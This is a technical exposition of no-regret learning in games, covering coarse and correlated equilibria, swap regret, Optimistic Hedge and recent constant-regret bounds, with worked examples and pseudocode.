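
### From low regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Let $\sigma$ be the empirical distribution of the joint actions $\alpha(1),\dots,\alpha(T)$, and suppose that every player's regret is at most $\delta T$. For any player $i$ and any action $b$,

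$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[u_i(b;\alpha_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}_\sigma[u_i(\alpha)] = \frac1T\sum_{t}\big(u_i(b;\alpha_{-i}(t)) - u_i(\alpha(t))\big) \le \frac{\text{Reg}_i(T)}{T} \le \delta.$$

No player can gain more than $\delta$ by committing to one action, so $\sigma$ is a $\delta$-coarse correlated equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on how the players chose their actions, and each may use a different rule.

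With full information, the same proof works for mixed strategies if $\sigma$ is the average over rounds of the product distributions $x_1(t)\otimes\dots\otimes x_N(t)$. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, point out that such an average need not itself be a product. The players' actions can therefore be correlated under $\sigma$ even if they randomise independently in every round.

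For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the full-information bound of 107 gives $\delta = 0.011$, whether there are two players or a hundred. Under pure-payoff feedback, the sampling term has to hold for all players at once. With a hundred players and a total failure probability of 1%, this term is 215, and adding it to the 107 gives $\delta = 0.032$.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret brings the players' separate average strategies close to a Nash equilibrium. Write $\bar x_i = \frac1T\sum_t x_i(t)$. Player 1's payoff is linear in player 2's strategy, so the average payoff of action $a$ over the run equals its payoff against the average opponent, $u_1(a;\bar x_2)$. The same holds for player 2. Adding the two average regrets gives

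$$\frac{\text{Reg}_1+\text{Reg}_2}{T} = \max_a u_1(a;\bar x_2) + \max_b u_2(b;\bar x_1) - \frac1T\sum_t\big(u_1(x(t)) + u_2(x(t))\big).$$

The last sum is zero because the payoffs cancel in every round. The remaining terms equal the exploitability gap of $(\bar x_1,\bar x_2)$, so the gap equals the sum of the average regrets. If payoffs lie in $[0,1]$ and add up to 1 instead of 0, subtracting one half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing any regret.

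In the running example, each player's average regret is at most 0.0107, so the gap is at most about 0.021. Each player's average payoff is also within 0.011 of the value of the game, because player 1 earns on average at least the value minus its own average regret and at most the value plus player 2's average regret.

The identity concerns only the averages. The strategies in individual rounds can keep cycling far from equilibrium.

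### Which regret guarantee sampled play needs

When players see only sampled actions, the identity still holds for the frequency with which they drew each action. Regret is now random, so what we can conclude about the gap depends on the type of regret bound.

| Feedback | Bound on the gap | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.021 | in every run |
| Pure payoffs | 0.021 | on average over runs |
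| Pure payoffs | 0.052 | with probability at least 98% |
| Bandit, Exp3-IX | 0.32 | on average over runs |
| Bandit, Exp3-IX | 0.43 | with probability at least 98% |
| Bandit, plain Exp3 | 0.14 | only for strategies averaged over many runs |

The bound for plain Exp3 is smaller than those for Exp3-IX, but it covers only pseudo-regret. Because pseudo-regret takes the expectation before the maximum and payoffs are linear in the opponent's frequencies, the two players' average pseudo-regrets add up to the gap of the expected frequencies, meaning the frequencies averaged over infinitely many runs. The gap in a single run can be much larger. Suppose player 1 of matching pennies picks a side at random before round 1 and keeps it, while player 2 alternates between Heads and Tails. Both have zero pseudo-regret, and their frequencies averaged over runs are exactly the equilibrium. But in every run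 player 2 could have won every round, and the gap is 1.

A user who keeps the strategies from one run needs a bound on expected regret or, better, a high-probability bound. With $N$ players, each bound should fail with probability at most $\delta/N$, so that all $N$ hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. Exp3-IX takes about 2.25 million rounds to bring the expected gap down to 0.021, 225 times as many as with full information.

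### What to store

To compute the average strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, a program needs only one running sum of strategies per player, which it divides by $T$ at the end. If the step size shrinks and the program multiplies each payoff by the current step size as it arrives, it should weight the strategies by the step sizes too. The regret proof then bounds the step-weighted regret by $\ln K + \frac18\sum_t\gamma_t^2$. With $\gamma_t = 1/\sqrt t$, the gap of the weighted averages is at most 0.036 in the running example, but plain averages have no such guarantee.

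In other games, the program has to store the joint distribution. It can keep a log of the joint actions, or of the strategy profiles under full information. To use the log, someone draws a round at random and announces it, and each player plays its part of that round. The log stays small even when the game has many joint actions. For ten players and 10,000 rounds, it holds 100,000 entries.

Storing each player's average separately instead can lose the equilibrium. Suppose the two friends met at café A in half of the rounds and at café B in the other half, which reproduces the public coin flip that earns each of them 0.8. Their separate averages are both $(0.5, 0.5)$. If each friend draws independently from these averages, they miss each other half the time and earn only 0.4 on average. Either friend could then earn 0.5 by always going to A, so the pair of averages isn't a Nash equilibrium.

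A cleverer way of averaging is unlikely to solve this in general. Soleymani and Piliouras recall that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Games with three or more players have a further problem, even if their payoffs sum to zero, because each player's payoff depends on the product of the others' probabilities, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

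The players' separate average strategies may not converge, even though their regret per round goes to zero. A classic example is Shapley's 1964 game, which is rock, paper, scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie. Its only Nash equilibrium has both players mixing evenly. *No-regret dynamics and fictitious play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2013) shows that in two-player games, the average strategies under low-regret rules behave in the long run like a continuous-time version of fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies. This result also covers exponential weights with a suitably shrinking step. In Shapley's game the averages must therefore approach either the equilibrium or a hexagon that they travel around forever, and almost all paths of continuous fictitious play end up on the hexagon.

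### A coarse correlated equilibrium of dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed with a game that has four actions per player. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives a version with concrete numbers, which we can read as another meeting of the two friends. Each now chooses a café and whether to walk there or take a taxi. Meeting is worth 1 at either café, and a taxi costs 1/3. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

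| | A, walk | A, taxi | B, walk | B, taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, walk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, taxi | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| B, walk | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, taxi | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Walking to a café always earns 1/3 more than taking a taxi there. If a coin decides whether both friends take a taxi to A or both take a taxi to B, each earns 2/3. A friend who committed to walking to A would meet the other only half the time and earn 1/2, and the other commitments do no better. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium in which each friend's regret is −1/6 per round, even though both waste money on a taxi in every round. It remains an equilibrium for any taxi fare up to 1/2.

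This is because a player who commits must give up both the taxi and the coordination. The definition doesn't cover the obvious improvement of going to the same café as before but on foot.

This is a coordination game in which every action has a duplicate with a lower payoff. Heliou and colleagues call it a variant of rock, paper, scissors, but its actions do not beat one another in a cycle.

Exponential weights itself would not produce this play in the long run. When players see all payoffs, the odds of taking a taxi to a café rather than walking shrink by a factor of $e^{\gamma/3}$ per round. With $\gamma = 0.043$, they fall below one in a thousand within 500 rounds. *Hedging under uncertainty* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2017) proves that dominated actions die out with probability 1 when players use Hedge. The example shows that low regret alone can't rule out such play, which matters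 when the learning rule is unknown or isn't exponential weights.

### Welfare guarantees in smooth games

In some games, low regret does guarantee a good total payoff, even if play never settles. Roughgarden identified a condition for this, which Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, restate for payoffs. Let $W(s)$ be the sum of all players' payoffs at the joint action $s$, and let OPT be its largest possible value. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if there is a joint action $s^*$ such that, for every $s$,

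$$\sum_i u_i(s_i^*; s_{-i}) \ge \lambda\,\text{OPT} - \mu\, W(s).$$

In words, players who switch to their part of $s^*$ one at a time do reasonably well in total, whatever the others are doing. Low regret means that each player earned at least as much as $s_i^*$ would have earned, minus the regret. Summing over players and rounds and applying the condition gives

$$\lambda T\,\text{OPT} - \mu\sum_t W(t) \;\le\; \sum_t W(t) + \sum_i \text{Reg}_i,$$

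where $W(t)$ is the total payoff in round $t$. Rearranging,

$$\frac1T\sum_t W(t) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\text{OPT} - \frac{1}{1+\mu}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \text{Reg}_i}{T}.$$

Two buskers each choose between a busy square, with takings of 1, and a side street, with takings of 0.6. If both choose the same place, they split its takings. The best total is 1.6, with one busker in each place. Let $s^*$ be the outcome with busker 1 in the square and busker 2 in the side street, and let $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/2$.

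| Busker 1, busker 2 | Total takings $W$ | Takings from $s^*$ actions | Required: $1.6 - W/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, square | 1 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Square, street | 1.6 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Street, square | 1.6 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Street, street | 0.6 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1.3 |

The condition holds in every row, so buskers with low regret together earn at least about 1.07, two thirds of the best total. After 10,000 rounds of exponential weights with full information, the regret term lowers this bound by less than 0.01. The bound is fairly tight, since the game has a mixed equilibrium in which both choose the square with probability 7/8 and together earn 1.125 on average.

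The guarantee depends heavily on the game. For the original coordination game, with $s^*$ sending both friends to café A, the best constants are $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 5/6$, which guarantee only 27% of the best total payoff. This is weaker than the payoff of 0.375 that low regret already guarantees each friend.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

A correlated equilibrium rules out the taxi rides. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from $\sigma$ and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains from any rule $F$ that replaces each recommended action $a$ by $F(a)$:

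$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[u_i(F(\alpha_i);\alpha_{-i})] \le \mathbb{E}_\sigma[u_i(\alpha)] \quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } F.$$

If the only rules allowed are those that always return the same action, the definition reduces to coarse correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium never puts weight on a strictly dominated action, because the player would gain by replacing it with the action that dominates it. In the taxi example, the rule "go to the recommended café, but walk" gains one third per round.

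The matching measure for a learner is swap regret, the most it could have gained by applying one replacement rule to its whole history:

$$\max_F\sum_t\sum_a x_a(t)\big(v_{F(a)}(t) - v_a(t)\big).$$

If every player's swap regret is at most $\delta T$, the empirical distribution of play is a $\delta$-correlated equilibrium, by the same argument as for ordinary regret. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, show how to turn any rule with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs $K$ copies of the rule, one for each action, and in every round does the following:

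1. Each copy $c$ proposes a mixed strategy $q_c$.
2. The player finds probabilities $p$ that satisfy $p_b = \sum_c p_c\,q_{cb}$ for every action $b$, and draws its action from $p$.
3. When the payoff vector $v$ arrives, copy $c$ receives the scaled vector $p_c v$.

Step 2 finds the stationary distribution $p$ of a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are the copies' proposals. Drawing an action from $p$ is then equivalent to drawing a copy from $p$ and drawing the action from that copy's proposal. For example, if copy A proposes $(0.9, 0.1)$ and copy B proposes $(0.3, 0.7)$, then $p = (0.75, 0.25)$. If the payoffs are $(0.2, 1)$, each copy receives them scaled by its probability under $p$. Copy A receives $(0.15, 0.75)$ and earns 0.21, while copy B receives $(0.05, 0.25)$ and earns 0.19. The total is 0.40, which is the player's expected payoff under $p$.

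This equality makes the proof work. Copy $c$ has regret at most $R_c$ against every action, including $F(c)$:

$$\sum_t p_c(t)\,v_{F(c)}(t) - \sum_t p_c(t)\sum_b q_{cb}(t)\,v_b(t) \le R_c.$$

The second term, summed over copies, is the player's own total payoff. The left-hand side is then the player's gain from the rule $F$, so the swap regret is at most $\sum_c R_c$.

With exponential weights, the earlier regret proof gives an explicit bound. The payoffs of copy $c$ lie between 0 and $p_c(t)$, so its regret is at most $\ln K/\gamma + \frac\gamma8\sum_t p_c(t)^2$. The squares sum to at most 1 over the copies, which leaves

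$$\frac{K\ln K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma T}{8}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{KT\ln K}{2}} \quad\text{at}\quad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{8K\ln K}{T}}.$$

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds the bound is 339, or 0.034 per round, compared with 0.011 for ordinary regret. The step of 0.136 is larger than before because each copy receives scaled-down payoffs. Blum and Mansour obtain a bound of the same order, $\sqrt{TK\log K}$, and prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{TK}$ against opponents who react to the player. Reaching a $\delta$-correlated equilibrium therefore takes on the order of $K\log K/\delta^2$ rounds, $K$ times as many as for the coarse version. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) gives a different reduction that arranges the copies in a tree and removes the dependence on the number of actions. The number of rounds grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so the method suits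 games with very many actions and a modest accuracy target.

Under bandit feedback, each copy can receive the importance-weighted loss estimate multiplied by $p_c$. If the player draws action $b$, the estimated loss of $b$ passed to copy $c$ is $p_c\ell_b/p_b$, which is at most $\ell_b/q_{cb}$ because $p_b\ge p_c q_{cb}$. The Exp3 proof then bounds the expected gain from any rule $F$ fixed in advance by $K\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. This bound has the same order as one that Blum and Mansour credit to Stoltz, and improves on their own by a factor of $\sqrt K$. In the running example it is 2,146, or 0.21 per round. Like a pseudo-regret bound, it applies only to the distribution of play averaged over many runs. Getting a correlated equilibrium from a single run again requires a high-probability bound.

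## Lower regret when all players follow the same rule

The regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$ hold even when opponents choose every payoff to hurt the player, which other learners don't do. A player's payoff vector changes only when the others change their strategies, and exponential weights with a small step changes a strategy only a little in each round. Under full-information feedback, a player can shift at most $\gamma/4$ of its probability per round, so no entry of another player's payoff vector can change by more than $(N-1)\gamma/4$. For two players with the step of 0.043 from the running example, this limit is 0.011. The latest payoff vector therefore forecasts the next one well, and players who use the forecast can bring their regret far below the worst case. Until the discussion of bandit feedback below, all players have full information and run the same rule.

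### Counting the latest payoff vector twice

Optimistic Hedge, which goes back to work by Rakhlin and Sridharan in 2013, keeps the same scores as exponential weights but adds the latest payoff vector a second time before applying the logit map. Writing $v_i(t)$ for $v_i(x(t))$,

$$Y_i(t+1) = Y_i(t) + \gamma v_i(t), \qquad x_i(t+1) = \Lambda_i\big(Y_i(t+1) + \gamma v_i(t)\big).$$

The extra copy of $v_i(t)$ is a guess at $v_i(t+1)$. The player removes it one round later, when the actual payoff vector arrives. Written in terms of probabilities instead of scores, the update multiplies each $x_{ia}(t)$ by $e^{\gamma(2v_{ia}(t)-v_{ia}(t-1))}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Players still use only their own payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled.

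In the coordination game with $\gamma = 1$, each friend using ordinary exponential weights goes to café A with probability 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70 in rounds 2 to 4. With Optimistic Hedge, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.71 and 0.84, because each friend acts as if they had already seen one more round of evidence.

### A regret bound that depends on how much payoffs change

Let $\Delta v_i(t) = v_i(t)-v_i(t-1)$ and $\Delta x_i(t) = x_i(t)-x_i(t-1)$. Write $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ for the largest absolute entry of a vector and $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute entries. Syrgkanis and colleagues proved that, for any sequence of payoffs, Optimistic Hedge satisfies

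$$\text{Reg}_i(T) \le \frac{\ln K}{\gamma} + \gamma\sum_t \|\Delta v_i(t)\|_\infty^2 - \frac{1}{4\gamma}\sum_t \|\Delta x_i(t)\|_1^2.$$

This property is called "regret bounded by variation in utilities", or RVU. Its terms come from comparing the player with an imaginary one who sees $v_i(t)$ before choosing $x_i(t)$. The imaginary player's regret is at most $\ln K/\gamma$, minus a deduction for each change of strategy. The real player's strategy differs from the imaginary one's by at most $\gamma$ times the forecast error, which adds at most $\gamma$ times the squared error to the regret in each round. Ordinary exponential weights has no forecast, so its middle term grows with the payoffs instead of their changes.

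In a game, one player's payoff changes come from the other players' strategy changes:

$$\|\Delta v_i(t)\|_\infty \le \sum_{j\ne i}\|\Delta x_j(t)\|_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i\|\Delta v_i(t)\|_\infty^2 \le (N-1)^2\sum_i\|\Delta x_i(t)\|_1^2.$$

Let $M$ be the sum of $\|\Delta x_i(t)\|_1^2$ over all players and rounds. Adding up the players' inequalities gives

$$\sum_i \text{Reg}_i(T) \le \frac{N\ln K}{\gamma} + \Big(\gamma(N-1)^2 - \frac{1}{4\gamma}\Big)M.$$

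With $\gamma = 1/(2(N-1))$ the bracket is zero, and the players' regrets add up to at most $2N(N-1)\ln K$, however long they play. This bound and the figures below leave out the first round, which has no earlier payoff vector and adds at most $\gamma$ per player. For two players with ten actions each, the bound is 9.2. In a zero-sum game, the resulting bound on the exploitability gap of the average strategies after 10,000 rounds is about 0.001, compared with 0.021 for ordinary exponential weights. In smooth games, the loss in total payoff due to regret shrinks like $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

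In two-player zero-sum games, each player's regret is also bounded. The two regrets sum to $T$ times an exploitability gap, so their sum is nonnegative. With $\gamma = 1/4$, the inequality above becomes $0 \le 8\ln K - \tfrac34 M$, so $M$ is at most $\tfrac{32}{3}\ln K$. Substituting this into one player's inequality gives a regret of at most $4\ln K + \tfrac14 M \le 6.7\ln K$, or about 15 with ten actions.

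Such large steps are risky if the opponent doesn't follow the rule, because the inequality then bounds regret only by a term of order $\gamma T$. Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore have the player track the sum of squared payoff changes and, whenever it exceeds the current budget, raise the budget and lower the step. This keeps the fast rates in self-play and guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, against any opponent.

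### From a power of T to bounds that never grow

In other games, a small sum of regrets doesn't guarantee that each player's regret is small, because regret can be very negative, as it was for the friends who took turns between the cafés. If one player's regret is −1,000, another's can be 1,000 while the sum is zero. Distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium depends on the largest regret, so we need to bound each player's regret separately.

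Syrgkanis and colleagues bounded each player's regret by discarding the negative term. With Optimistic Hedge, $\|\Delta x_j(t)\|_1$ is at most $2\gamma$, so a player's payoffs change by at most $2\gamma(N-1)$ per round and the regret is at most $\ln K/\gamma + 4\gamma^3(N-1)^2T$. Setting $\gamma = (N-1)^{-1/2}T^{-1/4}$ gives a bound of $(\ln K+4)\sqrt{N-1}\;T^{1/4}$. For two players, ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 63, compared with 107 for ordinary exponential weights.

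Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in Games*, lowered the exponent of $T$ to 1/6 for two players. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, used the same algorithm to replace the power of $T$ with $\log^4 T$ for any number of players. They showed that in self-play the payoffs change slowly, the changes also change slowly, and so on through about $\log T$ levels of differences. In 2022 Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues reached $\log T$ with a logarithmic regulariser, but their bound contains a factor $K$. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, reduced that factor to $\log^2 K$ by slowing the learning of players who do too well.

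In 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, by Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, and *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, by Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, independently proved regret bounds that do not grow with $T$, within days of each other. Both replaced the one-round forecast with a higher-order one, which uses a longer record of payoffs and whose order grows with the number of players. Soleymani and Piliouras soon obtained a constant bound with a forecast that needs only the latest round. Their algorithm is a form of regret matching, which weights actions by how much more they would have earned than the player did. It multiplies these weights by the latest payoffs instead of adding those payoffs to the totals.

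Ha (2026) also lowered the regret bound for plain Optimistic Hedge to $\log T$ in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, and removed the dependence on $T$ in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. The second proof relies on an abstract finiteness theorem and does not show how the constant depends on $N$ and $K$. In November, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that this constant must be exponentially large in some games with three or more players. Ha and Luo (2026) avoided the exponential constant by using an adaptive step in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*.

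| Source | Rule | Regret of each player, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | Optimistic Hedge | $\sqrt N\,\ln K\;T^{1/4}$ |
| Chen and Peng | Optimistic Hedge, two players | $(\ln K)^{5/6}\,T^{1/6}$ |
| Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich | Optimistic Hedge | $N\ln K\,(\ln T)^4$ |
| Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues | Logarithmic regulariser | $NK\ln T$ |
| Soleymani and colleagues | Optimistic Hedge, adaptive step | $N(\ln K)^2\ln T$ |
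| Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar | Higher-order forecast | $N^{21}(\ln K)^4$ |
| Abbadi and colleagues | Higher-order forecast | $N^3(\ln K)^2$ |
| Ha | Optimistic Hedge | $\sqrt N\,\ln K\,\ln T$ |
| Soleymani and Piliouras | Regret matching with a forecast | $\sqrt N\,\ln K$ |
| Ha | Optimistic Hedge, fixed step | constant in $T$, dependence on $N$ and $K$ unknown |
| Dagan and colleagues | Optimistic Hedge, fixed step, two players | $K\ln K$ |
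| Dagan and colleagues | Optimistic Hedge, fixed step, three or more players | at least $2^{cNK}$ in some games, with a constant $c>0$ |
| Ha and Luo | Optimistic Hedge, adaptive step | $\sqrt N\,\ln K$ |

The $\sqrt N$ in several rows comes from a better way of measuring movement. The earlier argument adds up the opponents' movements and squares the sum, which introduces a factor of $N$, and then sums over players, which introduces another. This forces a step of order $1/N$. Soleymani and Piliouras instead measure the distance between the square roots of the probabilities. When players draw independently, the squared distance between two joint distributions is at most the sum of the players' own squared distances. This leaves only one factor of $N$, so the step can be of order $1/\sqrt N$.

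### Slow and fast oscillations

Most of the recent proofs for Optimistic Hedge start from a sharper version of the RVU inequality, due to Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich. Write $\mathrm{Var}_x(z)$ for the variance of the entry $z_a$ when the action $a$ is drawn from $x$. For $\gamma \le 1/8$,

$$\text{Reg}_i(T) \le \frac{\ln K}{\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{3}\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_{x_i(t)}\big(\Delta v_i(t)\big) - \frac{\gamma}{3}\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_{x_i(t)}\big(v_i(t-1)\big).$$

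Regret stays bounded if the round-to-round changes in payoffs vary at most half as much as the payoffs themselves, apart from a constant. Payoffs that drift or oscillate slowly meet this condition, but those that oscillate quickly may not, even if the oscillations are tiny.

Suppose the payoff difference between two actions follows a cosine wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per round. Dagan and colleagues find that, to leading order, this adds regret to Optimistic Hedge in proportion to $\tfrac12-\cos\omega$ per round. For ordinary exponential weights, the factor is $\tfrac12$ at every frequency. A wave with a period of six rounds therefore adds no regret to Optimistic Hedge, while slower waves reduce its regret and faster ones increase it. At a period of three rounds, the wave adds twice as much regret to Optimistic Hedge as to ordinary exponential weights.

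Regret can grow without limit even when the cycle is only four rounds long. In the table, one group of actions has payoffs $d$ higher than another group's in round 1 of each cycle and $d$ lower in round 3.

| Round of the cycle | Payoff lead of the first group | Its score lead from past payoffs | Its score lead with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | $\gamma d$ | $2\gamma d$ |
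| 3 | $-d$ | $\gamma d$ | $\gamma d$ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | $-\gamma d$ |

The player favours the first group most in round 2, when the choice makes no difference, and still favours it in round 3, when it is worse. With two equally large groups, the player loses about $\gamma d^2/4$ per cycle, while always playing either group has a net payoff of zero. For $d = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the regret grows by about 16 every 10,000 rounds.

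### Two players are safe at a fixed step, three are not

Dagan and colleagues prove that two players cannot produce such oscillations if the step is small enough. There is an absolute constant $c$ such that, for any $\gamma \le c/K$, each player's regret is at most $\ln K/\gamma + \gamma$ after any number of rounds. At $\gamma = c/K$, this bound is of order $K\ln K$.

The proof first assumes that player 2's payoffs stay fixed over a window of about $K$ rounds. Player 2's probabilities are then exponentials in time divided by their sum, so player 1's payoffs are ratios of sums of $K$ exponentials. A classical inequality limits how fast such a function can change relative to its own size. Player 2's payoffs actually do change, but only when player 1's probabilities change, which happens only when player 1's payoffs differ between actions. The error from this assumption is therefore small compared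 with the negative term in the regret bound, which offsets it.

With three players this argument fails, because players 2 and 3 can keep causing each other to change strategy while player 1's strategy stays fixed. Dagan and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound. In their game, players 1 and 2 play against each other and ignore player 3, whose payoffs depend only on its own action and player 1's. If players 1 and 2 settle into a cycle of four rounds, player 3's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

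Getting two players to cycle that fast is the hard part, since with a small step their oscillations take on the order of $1/\gamma$ rounds or more. The construction speeds up a slow oscillation by repeated doubling. Suppose the scores of two actions move in opposite directions, as $z$ and $-z$ with $z = r\cos\omega t$. Their combined weight is

$$e^{z}+e^{-z} \approx 2 + z^2 = 2 + \tfrac{r^2}{2}\big(1+\cos 2\omega t\big),$$

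which oscillates twice as fast as either action. If the payoffs of other actions depend on this combined weight, those actions oscillate at double the speed too. The actual game uses blocks of eight actions, each driven by the block before it. A first block with a period of 256 rounds needs six more blocks to reach a period of four, so players 1 and 2 need 56 actions each.

Because each doubling requires only eight actions, $K$ actions are enough to force large regret at any step down to roughly $K2^{-K/8}$. At even smaller steps, the first term of the bound, $\ln K/\gamma$, is exponentially large, and learning is so slow that a player can incur almost this much regret even if the payoffs never change. Every fixed step below some absolute constant therefore leads to exponentially large regret in some game with sufficiently many actions. With more players, each additional pair adds its own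 blocks, and the regret becomes exponential in $NK$.

This doesn't contradict the $\log T$ bound, which uses a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. But it means that a constant of this size is useless in practice, since the logarithmic bound stays smaller until $T$ is astronomically large. The game was also constructed as a worst case. The theorem doesn't give the rate of the linear growth, and the oscillations that cause it are small.

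### An adaptive step that removes the exponential

Ha and Luo's remedy builds on cautious optimism, an idea from Soleymani and colleagues. In the RVU inequality, a player's total movement is limited by its regret bound minus its actual regret. A player with very negative regret may therefore have moved a great deal, which makes the other players' payoffs less stable. Such a player is far ahead of every fixed action, so it can learn more slowly and should reduce its step size.

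Let $G_a$ be the total payoff of action $a$ so far and $E$ the player's own total expected payoff. The algorithm monitors the soft regret

$$S = \frac1\gamma\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_a e^{\gamma G_a}\Big) - E,$$

which lies between the ordinary regret minus $\ln K/\gamma$ and the ordinary regret. In the code, $b$ is the inverse of the step size, so a larger $b$ means slower learning.

```
Given: N players, K actions
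B ← 128 · √N,   C ← 16 · (1 + ln K)
G[1..K] ← 0,   E ← 0,   b ← B,   x[a] ← 1/K for each action a

In each round:
1.  play x and observe the payoff vector v
2.  for each action a:   G[a] ← G[a] + v[a]
3.  E ← E + sum of x[a] · v[a]
4.  S ← b · ln( average over a of exp(G[a] / b) ) − E
5.  b ← √( B² + (S / C)² )
6.  for each action a:   x[a] ← exp( (G[a] + v[a]) / b )
7.  divide every x[a] by their sum
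```

As before, the program should subtract the largest total payoff before taking exponentials and, in line 4, add it back afterwards. If all players run this algorithm, each player's regret is at most $5120\sqrt N\ln K$ for every $T$.

The proof rests on line 5, which keeps $S/b$ between $-C$ and $C$ automatically. Let $P$ be the largest total forecast error of any player, and $Q$ the largest total shift in strategy that the forecasts cause, with each round weighted by the square of the step. An inequality of the RVU type, combined with the lower limit on $S/b$, gives $B^2Q \le 2C + 3P$. In self-play, one player's forecast errors come from the others' movements, which gives $P \le 6/B^2 + 1024NQ$. Since $B^2 = 16{,}384N$, substituting the former into the latter yields

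$$P \le \frac{6}{B^2} + \frac{C}{8} + \frac{3P}{16}.$$

The coefficient of $P$ on the right is below 1, so $P$ is at most $C/4$. Without the lower limit on $S/b$, the argument would fail because nothing would bound $Q$.

The algorithm no longer works if line 5 uses the ordinary regret instead of $S$. Bad actions always keep some probability, which adds to the ordinary regret. The added regret lowers the step, and the lower step makes the bad actions' probabilities fall more slowly. Ha and Luo construct a two-player game with four actions in which this cycle makes regret grow linearly, whatever the initial step.

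In simulations, the regret of Optimistic Hedge with a fixed step grew exponentially with both the number of players and the number of actions, while the adaptive version's regret stayed much lower. Against arbitrary opponents, the adaptive algorithm's regret is at most $9\sqrt{T\ln K}$ once $T$ is at least $B^2\ln K$. This bound is about 13 times the one for ordinary exponential weights.

### When the better guarantees start to pay

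The constants in these theorems are large. The next table gives the bounds for two players with ten actions each. Abbadi and colleagues assume payoffs between −1 and 1, so the table lists half their bound.

| Guarantee | $T=10^4$ | $T=10^6$ | $T=10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exponential weights, step tuned to $T$ | 107 | 1,073 | 33,900 |
| Optimistic Hedge, Syrgkanis and colleagues | 63 | 199 | 1,120 |
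| Regret matching, Soleymani and Piliouras | 584 | 584 | 584 |
| Adaptive Optimistic Hedge, Ha and Luo | 16,700 | 16,700 | 16,700 |
| Higher-order forecast, Abbadi and colleagues | 18,500 | 18,500 | 18,500 |

Ha and Luo's guarantee beats the ordinary bound only after roughly 240 million rounds. Their proof gives a tighter bound of $BC$, about 9,570 here, which would lower that threshold to 80 million. Over 10,000 rounds, both bounds are close to or above the largest possible regret. With $B = 181$, the step starts at 0.0055 and halves only once the soft regret reaches about 16,600 in either direction, so in a run of 10,000 rounds the algorithm is close to Optimistic Hedge with a small fixed step.

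Soleymani and Piliouras prove a bound of $96\sqrt N(2+\ln K)$, which becomes smaller than the ordinary one after about 300,000 rounds. Their bound guarantees a 0.001-coarse correlated equilibrium after 584,000 rounds, and the ordinary one does so after 1.15 million. If the players know $T$ in advance, the old $T^{1/4}$ bound is smaller than both for $T$ between about 1,200 and 74 million. Actual regret may be far below all of these upper bounds, so a user choosing between the algorithms for a short run should test them on the game in question.

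### Sampling noise hides the forecast under bandit feedback

All of these results require players to observe the payoff vector against the others' mixed strategies. If both friends in the coordination game keep mixing evenly, the first friend's payoff vector against the mixed strategy stays the same, but with pure-payoff feedback the observed vector jumps at random between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6)$. The latest observation then fails to predict the next one half the time. The sum of squared changes therefore grows in proportion to $T$, and a smaller step size does not reduce this sum.

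Bandit feedback makes the jumps larger still. When the player draws a rarely chosen action, its importance-weighted estimate can be many times its payoff, and Optimistic Hedge would forecast the same large value for the next round. Abbadi and colleagues note that, without mixed payoff vectors, standard lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases.

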